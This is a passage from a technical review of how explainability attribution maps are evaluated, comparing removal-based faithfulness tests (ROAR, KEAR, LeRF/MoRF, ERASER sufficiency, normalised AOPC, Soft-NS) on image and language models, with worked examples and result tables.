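Tomsett and colleagues note that ROAR can't be used to evaluate an individual map, because it produces one accuracy for the whole dataset. It may also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and one other method did slightly better than its own method, InputIBA, on CIFAR-10, and that smoothing the InputIBA maps removed the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. A likely reason is that following a smooth map removes whole patches, while following a scattered one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones. So when Grad-CAM beats a gradient map on such a test,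 smoothness could explain the result.

### A keep-the-top remedy

Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR's surprising results come from evidence that remains in the image after removal. Some of this evidence is redundant with what was removed. Some is in pixels with negative scores, which can be part of the object but stay in place because ROAR removes the highest-scored pixels first.

A feature that supports a class can get a negative score when the map explains the softmax confidence. Suppose the logits for "dog" and "wolf" are equal without a patch of fur, and the fur raises the dog logit by 0.5 and the wolf logit by 1.5. The fur lowers the confidence in "dog" from 50% to 27%, so the map gives it a negative score. ROAR then leaves the fur in the image, and a new network can learn to recognise dogs from it.

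As a first remedy, Cai and colleagues consider removing pixels in order of absolute score. When they removed 90% of the features this way using Integrated Gradients, accuracy fell to 6% below random removal, as expected of a useful map. Redundant features can still distort the result, so they prefer a test that keeps the top-scored pixels, which they call KEAR (Keep and Retrain).

They also propose two versions that need less compute because they start from the model being explained. KAFT fine-tunes the whole model on a fifth of the training images, while KAFT-C fine-tunes only the final classification layer, on a tenth of them. KAFT-C can be about 100 times faster than KEAR. It also stays closer to the original question, because a new final layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers discard. In the example with two equal inputs, a map that highlights the unused x₂ would fail under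 KAFT-C.

Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small datasets, with 90% of the features removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, and Integrated Gradients was the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on another. Under KEAR, KAFT and KAFT-C, Integrated Gradients came first on every dataset.

They count this consistency in favour of their tests, partly because they expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would do best. Relying on that expectation weakens the argument, because a test should be able to contradict what theory predicts. The tests also used the baseline of Integrated Gradients as the replacement value, which may have favoured that method.

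The mask can also leak information about the class when the top pixels are kept, and here a leak improves the score. Qin and colleagues give an extreme case with VIBI, a method that trains a pixel selector and a classifier together. On handwritten digits, the classifier reached 72% accuracy from a single selected pixel in an irrelevant area, because the pixel's position had become a code for the digit. A KEAR or KAFT result is therefore easier to trust when it is reported with the accuracy of a classifier trained on the masks alone.

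### When the two orders really disagree

LeRF and MoRF can prefer different maps even when the replacement value is perfect. The four-input model used earlier,

f = 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃ − 0.1·x₄ + 0.1,

has no images, blur or noise that could confuse it. All inputs equal 1, and removal sets them to 0.

| Ranking | Class scores under LeRF | LeRF mean (higher is better) | Class scores under MoRF | MoRF mean (lower is better) |
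|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.9, 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.44 |

The first ranking scores better under LeRF, and the second scores better under MoRF. The gap between the two curves is 0.24 for both rankings, so the ABPC doesn't distinguish them.

This happens because x₁ and x₂ are redundant with each other. Once x₁ is kept, x₂ adds nothing, so the best ranking for sufficiency puts x₃ second. But removing x₁ does no damage until x₂ is also removed, so the best ranking for necessity puts x₁ and x₂ together at the top.

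This conflict would be impossible if every feature contributed independently. The class score from any set of features plus the score from all the others would then equal the intact score plus the empty score, here 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Each step of LeRF keeps exactly the features that a matching step of MoRF removes, so the two means would also add up to 1.0, and any ranking with a higher LeRF mean would have a lower MoRF mean. In this model, the means add up to 1.24 for the first ranking and 1.12 for the second. The excess over 1.0 is 0.6 times the share of steps that keep one of x₁ and x₂ and remove the other, which is two in five for the first ranking and one in five for the second.

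Qin and colleagues make the same argument about photographs, in reply to Rong and colleagues. They compare two maps of a picture of a ship. One scatters its high scores over the ship, the sea and the sky, and the other covers the ship completely. The scattered map can do better in LeRF, because keeping only its highlighted pixels preserves something of every part of the scene. The map that covers the ship does better in MoRF, because removing its highlighted pixels takes away the ship's whole outline. The conflict comes from information that highlighted and unhighlighted pixels share, and a better replacement value wouldn't resolve it.

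Qin and colleagues therefore score the two parts separately at a fixed size. Their attribution method, DoRaR (Double-sided Remove and Reconstruct), trains a selector to choose a set number of squares. One generative model rebuilds the image from the selected squares, another rebuilds it from the rest, and the original classifier labels both. The selector learns to choose squares that make the first label accurate and the second inaccurate. To compare other attribution methods, they train new generative models for each one and report the same two accuracies.

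On handwritten digits divided into 49 squares, six rival methods each selected four squares. Accuracy from the selected squares ranged from 15.1% for SmoothGrad to 80.7% for Real-X, a method that trains a selector. Accuracy from the other 45 squares ranged only from 88.0% to 90.8%. Only the sufficiency test separated the methods, because the digits were so redundant that removing any method's four best squares made little difference. Hooker and colleagues found the opposite with retraining, so neither removal order is always more sensitive.

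With 24 squares selected, Real-X had the more sufficient selection and Guided Feature Inversion the more necessary one.

| Method | Accuracy from the selected squares | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Real-X | 89.0% | 72.8% |
| Guided Feature Inversion | 87.4% | 59.4% |

These accuracies depend on the generative models as well as the maps. The generators learn partly from the classifier's predictions, so they could learn to infer the class from the mask. Qin and colleagues concede that they can't entirely remove information about the class from the mask. They expect to detect a map that relies on it by a high accuracy from the rest of the image, because the unselected pixels would still contain the real evidence.

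### Telling an artefact from a real conflict

A practical first check is to repeat both removal orders with replacement values that fail in different ways, such as the dataset mean, noisy linear imputation and values from random training images. If two maps swap places in LeRF when only the replacement value changes, the tester can't attribute their original ranking to the maps alone. Noise-averaged Integrated Gradients moved from last to first in MoRF after such a change.

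If LeRF and MoRF each give a stable ranking but still disagree, redundancy becomes the more likely explanation. In the four-input model, setting removed inputs to 0.5 instead of 0 raises the LeRF means to 0.82 and 0.79 and the MoRF means to 0.70 and 0.67, but the same ranking still scores better under each order.

The tester can then keep the same number of features from each map and record the class score from the kept features and from the rest. If each set supports the prediction on its own, the evidence is redundant and the conflict between the removal orders is real.

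A LeRF result that holds across replacement values can still have a trivial explanation. Tomsett and colleagues found that an edge detector had one of the best LeRF scores with both mean and random colours. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and removing them has little effect on the model. Two of the attribution methods, Gradient × Input and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), did worse than a random order in LeRF, although they did well in MoRF. Both give negative scores to evidence against the class, so LeRF removes that evidence first. But the model was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing this evidence could barely raise its confidence. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, both methods beat the random order.

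### How stable the rankings are

Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and the edge detector on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one network with an accuracy of 86%. They removed single pixels and asked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Their measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between images and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

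The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for MoRF with the mean colour. The highest for LeRF was 0.28, with random colours. When only two methods are compared on many images, alpha equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method wins. An alpha of 0.65 then corresponds to winning on 90% of images and an alpha of 0.28 to winning on 76%, so a method can be reliably better on average and still lose on about one image in four.

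Tomsett and colleagues stopped after replacing 100 of the 1,024 pixels, with 90% of the image intact, so their LeRF scores are weak evidence of sufficiency. They don't discuss this limitation. Alpha was also still rising when they stopped, from 0.05 after 20 pixels to 0.24 after 100 with the mean colour, and a full run might have given more consistent rankings.

Across images, the loss of confidence under MoRF correlated positively with the loss under LeRF, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Since a large loss is good in MoRF and bad in LeRF, a SHAP map that did well by one order tended to do badly by the other. One explanation is that some images lose confidence whatever the tester removes. The scores also varied by class. Frogs generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than other classes, so a sample with many frogs would shift both averages.

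Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, asked whether average rankings carry over to other networks and datasets. They tested eight attribution methods with six convolutional networks and four datasets, in both removal orders, which gave 26 rankings. They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong, one between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate, and anything lower weak.

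| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

A different method can rank first even when two rankings are strongly correlated. If the best of eight methods falls to fourth place and the next three each move up by one, the correlation is still 0.86.

The rankings hardly changed between training checkpoints of the same network after the first 100 epochs. This suggests that the differences between networks are systematic, in which case testing more images won't remove them.

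ROAD made the two removal orders agree more than a fixed replacement value did in Rong and colleagues' experiments, but they still disagree substantially. Duan and colleagues ran ROAD in both orders on two combinations of network and dataset and found no strong correlation among the four rankings. This fits Rong and colleagues' results better than it first appears, because the correlation of 0.58 they found between the orders, without retraining, would count as weak on the same scale.

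Duan and colleagues respond by combining all 26 rankings into one overall ranking, with Gradient × Input first and Integrated Gradients second. This may help readers choose a default method, but it averages MoRF with LeRF, so a reader who cares about sufficiency would need a ranking built only from the LeRF results.

Cai and colleagues later extended the comparison to a transformer, a type of network that Duan and colleagues left out. On ImageNet, they measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-scored pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. Larger areas are better.

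| Attribution method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Gradient × Input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.71, which is moderate on the same scale. The same method ranks first, but Integrated Gradients falls from second place to fourth, and its curves are hard to tell from random. Cai and colleagues suspect that the attribution method itself fails on this network, for example because contributions cancel along the path from the baseline to the image. A change in ranking between networks can therefore be a correct result.

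### Matching the test to the question

The number of images needed for a comparison depends on how much the difference between two maps varies from image to image. A tester can run both on about 100 images, compute the standard deviation s of the per-image differences, and estimate

n = (1.96 · s/h)²,

where h is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. If s is 0.15 and h is 0.01, the comparison needs 865 images. Doubling the margin to 0.02 reduces this to 217.

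| Question | Order | Replacement value | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the highlighted features enough for this model, on average? | LeRF, run to the end | Dataset mean and noisy linear imputation, reported separately | n from the formula, with every class represented |
| Does the model need the highlighted features? | MoRF | The same two | n from the formula |
| Is this particular map sufficient for this prediction? | LeRF on that image | The same two, plus values from random training images | One image, with repeated random draws until the average settles |
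| Why do LeRF and MoRF disagree? | Both, plus the scores of the kept part and the rest at equal size | At least three that fail in different ways | n from the formula, with the same images throughout |
| Do the highlighted pixels contain enough information to learn the task? | Keep the top pixels and retrain | A fixed value, with a classifier trained on the masks alone as a control | The full training and test sets, with about five training runs |
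| Which attribution method is a good default? | LeRF and MoRF, ranked separately | Dataset mean and noisy linear imputation | n from the formula for each of several networks and datasets |

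## Applying the tests to text and language models

To run these tests on text, a tester has to decide how to remove a word and which output to track. The features are words or tokens, the units of text a language model reads. A token may be a whole word or part of one. Removing only part of a word can leave a fragment with a different meaning, so it is safer to add up the scores of a word's tokens and remove them together.

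### Removing a word

| Removal | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The remaining words, closed up | The words can form a new sentence with another meaning |
| Mask token | A placeholder that models such as BERT saw in training | The model can tell that a word is missing |
| Padding or end-of-sequence token | A token that normally fills out or ends a text | The model may treat the text as finished |
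| Zero embedding | Zeros in place of the vector that represents the word | The input is unlike anything in training |
| Attention mask | The full text, with the removed words hidden from the model's attention | The gaps are unfamiliar, but every word keeps its position |

The model often limits which tokens can replace the removed text. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses mask tokens for most models but end-of-sequence tokens for GPT-2, which has no mask or padding token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens.

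As with images, the method of removal can change the result. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found in *ICE* that deletion typically inflates faithfulness estimates on short texts, but the pattern reverses on long ones. They recommend comparing results across removal methods instead of relying on a single score.

Like an image classifier, a text classifier returns a probability for each class. A decoder-only language model, such as Llama, returns a probability for every token that could come next, so the tester tracks the probability of one chosen token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used the first token of the answer. In one example, the model reads an unrelated piece of fiction, a sentence about photosynthesis and a question about where photosynthesis happens, and the chosen token is "leaves". For longer outputs, *Faithfulness Evaluation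 for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) ran its test at every fifth generated token and averaged the results.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes a direct test of sufficiency called recovery. The tester sets the embeddings of all but the K highest-scored tokens to zero and measures how much the probability of the correct next token changes, which should be little if the map is good.

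### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in ERASER

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a passage a rationale, and use the same word for the words that an attribution method selects. If m(x)_j is the model's probability for its predicted class j on the text x, and r is the rationale, their two faithfulness scores are

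comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j,

where x \ r is the text without the rationale. Comprehensiveness tests necessity, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency measures the drop when the model sees only the rationale, so a small drop is good. The name is misleading, because a higher "sufficiency" means that the words are less sufficient. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this convention.

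Keeping the k highest-scored of n words leaves the same text as removing the other n − k words, lowest first. Sufficiency is therefore the distance between the intact score and one point on the LeRF curve. Edin and colleagues average this distance over the whole run:

sufficiency = f(x) − (1/n) · Σ_{k=1}^{n} f(x_LeRF⁽ᵏ⁾).

A higher LeRF curve always gives a lower sufficiency score. The single-point version of the score resembles Average Drop with a hard mask, but it doesn't divide by the starting confidence or clip gains to zero. A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore counts as 0.40, not 50%.

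DeYoung and colleagues also average the drop over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These points all fall in the second half of a LeRF run, where the evidence about sufficiency is strongest. The percentages suit long documents better than short ones. In the dataset of medical trial reports, which average 4,761 tokens, the top 1% is about 48 tokens. In e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, texts average 16 tokens, so even the top 5% is less than one token.

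The table gives this averaged sufficiency for three of the datasets. LIME repeatedly removes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in output.

| Source of the scores | Movie reviews | FEVER (fact checking) | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.112 | 0.136 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.014 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.122 | 0.487 |

A sufficiency of 0.122 on FEVER is no better than the score for randomly chosen words. On e-SNLI, attention does worse than random. LIME has the lowest score on six of the seven datasets, which is not very surprising because LIME also works by removing words and observing the output.

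### A six-word sentence

The attribution scores and confidences in this example are invented. A classifier reads "The film was not very good" and predicts with 0.92 confidence that the review is negative. Two attribution maps score "not" at 0.50, "very" at 0.08, "film" at 0.03, "was" at 0.01 and "The" at 0, and differ only on "good". Map A gives it 0.30 because it completes the phrase "not good", while Map B gives it −0.20 because "good" by itself is praise.

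| Words removed | Text left by map A | Confidence | Text left by map B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The film was not very good | 0.92 | The film was not very good | 0.92 |
| 1 | film was not very good | 0.92 | The film was not very | 0.76 |
| 2 | film not very good | 0.91 | film was not very | 0.74 |
| 3 | not very good | 0.91 | film not very | 0.72 |
| 4 | not good | 0.90 | not very | 0.70 |
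| 5 | not | 0.66 | not | 0.66 |
| 6 | (empty) | 0.50 | (empty) | 0.50 |

The mean confidence after the six removals is 0.80 for map A and 0.68 for map B, so their sufficiency scores are 0.12 and 0.24. Map A's lower score is better. If the tester keeps only the top two words, the scores are 0.02 for "not good" and 0.22 for "not very".

Map B scores better on comprehensiveness. Deleting map A's top two words leaves "The film was very", and the classifier's confidence that the review is negative falls to, say, 0.55. Deleting map B's top two leaves "The film was good", and the confidence falls to 0.05. The drop is 0.37 for map A and 0.87 for map B, because deleting map B's words turns a complaint into praise. If a mask token replaced each deleted word, the model could at least detect that something came before "good".

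### Least Relevant First on language models

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, ran LeRF and MoRF on BERT classifiers with four review datasets. They used 2,000 random test texts from each, except for SST2, a smaller set of film-review sentences, which they used in full. They removed 10% to 90% of the tokens in steps of 10%, recorded the average drop in confidence at each step, and reported the area under the curve. A better attribution map gives a smaller area in LeRF and a larger one in MoRF.

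The Contrast-CAT method compares the model's internal activations for a text with those for texts to which the model gives almost no probability of belonging to the class. It had the best result on all four datasets in both orders. The table shows it with three of the eleven rival methods.

| Method | LeRF, Amazon | MoRF, Amazon | LeRF, SST2 | MoRF, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.058 | 0.703 | 0.147 | 0.654 |
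| AttCAT | 0.078 | 0.527 | 0.205 | 0.461 |
| Raw attention | 0.133 | 0.424 | 0.249 | 0.386 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.707 | 0.054 | 0.681 | 0.109 |

LeRF is a fairer test of Contrast-CAT than MoRF, because the method selects its maps in nearly the same way that MoRF scores them. It builds many candidate maps, deletes the top-scored tokens from each, and keeps only the maps for which the deletion causes a large drop.

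Reversing a ranking swaps its LeRF and MoRF results, so attention × gradient with its ranking reversed would score 0.054 and 0.707 on Amazon, slightly better than Contrast-CAT in both orders. The same is true on SST2, but not on the other two datasets. A sign error in the code could produce this pattern, for instance if the gradient came from a loss that falls as the class score rises. Contrast-CAT's lead over the strongest possible version of its rivals may therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.

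*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* applies Least Relevant First to decoder-only models under the name Least Influential First. It hides tokens with an attention mask but stops at 20% of the context, which is too early to test sufficiency.

### Why raw scores differ between models

Researchers also use these scores to compare models, for example to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. Edin and colleagues define the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) as the average drop in output, whatever the removal order. They found eleven studies in leading venues that use AOPC to compare models. They show that the best and worst possible AOPC depend on the model, so the same score can be good for one model and poor for another.

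Their toy models take four inputs, all equal to 1, and return 1.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The lowest value is the best possible sufficiency score, and the highest is the best possible comprehensiveness score. In the top row, LeRF with a perfect map removes x₃, x₁, x₂ and x₄ in that order. The drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50. A perfect map of the model in the row below scores 0.35, only because that model relies mostly on one input.

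Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the limits for the same model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

The best sufficiency is then 0 and the best comprehensiveness is 1. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give values between −1 and 0, but its algorithm subtracts the lower limit.)

For texts of up to 12 words, they find the limits by trying every removal order. Twelve words have about 479 million orders, but the output depends only on which words are missing, so the model needs to process at most 4,096 different texts. For longer texts, they use beam search, which starts with the intact text, tries removing each word, and keeps the B partial orders with the largest total drop so far. It extends each order by one more word and repeats until no words are left. A second search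 keeps the smallest totals. Together, the two searches take on the order of B·N² forward passes for N words.

A beam of five was enough for most datasets, but the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000. With a beam of five, a 100-token text took about a minute on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and a 512-token text took about ten minutes.

On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. To see how much rescaling changes the rankings, Edin and colleagues computed Kendall's rank correlation between raw and normalised scores, which equals 1 if the order stays the same. The following values are for sufficiency on the longer texts.

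| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rescaling hardly changes the rankings of attribution methods because the limits do not depend on the map. For one model and one text, it can't change which map scores better. It can only change the average over texts, by giving more weight to texts whose limits are close together. Raw scores are therefore usually good enough for choosing between maps of one model, but not for claiming that one model has more faithful explanations than another. Edin and colleagues say that the eleven studies may need to be re-evaluated, though they did not rerun them.

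Normalisation also changes what the score measures. A normalised score of 0 means that no other ranking would do better, even if a few words are not enough. The model in the last row of the toy table has a normalised sufficiency of 0 under its best map but a raw score of 0.65, because it needs x₁ and x₂ together. A claim about sufficiency therefore also needs the raw score.

### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

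Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency) keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, from 0 to 1. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the draws, and the test sets its embedding to zero in the rest. Soft-NS is meant to use the size of the scores as well as their order, and to avoid the unnatural texts produced by removing every word below a cutoff.

The test compares the model's next-token probabilities p on the full text with its probabilities p′ on the perturbed text, over the whole vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance:

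H = (1/√2) · √( Σ_i (√p_i − √p′_i)² ).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If Δ is the distance for the perturbed text and Δ₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀.

Higher scores are better here, unlike in ERASER. The companion score for necessity, Soft-NC, removes each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and divides the resulting distance by Δ₀.

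Huang and Chan note that the average attribution score is also the expected share of words kept, so a method that assigns higher scores shows the model more of the text. They demonstrate this with Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews, using their own method, Grad-ELLM, and Value Zeroing, which scores each word by the effect of zeroing its internal representation.

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
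|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Input × Gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores come second because they keep the most words. Pramanik and colleagues used Soft-NS and Soft-NC to compare HETA with nine other methods, so differences in the number of words kept could affect their results too.

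The correction, π-Soft-NS, raises every score in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target share π. Suppose one map scores four words 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another has the squares of these scores, 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04. Both rank the words identically, but the original map keeps 1.6 words on average and the squared one keeps 0.88. For a target of 40%, α is 1 for the original map and 0.5 for the squared one, which makes the two maps identical and gives them the same test result.

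Huang and Chan repeated this for targets from 5% to 95%, with 15 random draws at each, and reported the area under the curve. Random scores fell to last place on all five datasets with both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Value Zeroing, which had been last before the correction, was among the top two on IMDb with both models. Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine on average with both models, even though Huang and Chan had used the corrected scores to choose how many of its layers to combine for each dataset. No method was clearly best, since the top seven were within 0.02 of each other.

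On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, random scores still beat DeepLIFT, Input × Gradient and Saliency on IMDb. The attribution methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the maps rank the top words badly. Either way, these results give little support to the claim that a few highlighted words are sufficient.

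The correction can't reach every target when a map contains zeros. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so if 60% of the words score zero, no positive power can raise the expected share kept above 40%. A tester can't compare a sparse map with a dense one at higher targets without first giving the zeros a small positive value.

Soft masks on images raise the same problem, and the power transformation would work there too. Before computing Average Drop, a tester could raise each Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ map to the power that gives it a chosen average, such as 0.2. This equalises total brightness, but matching the area kept still requires a hard mask.
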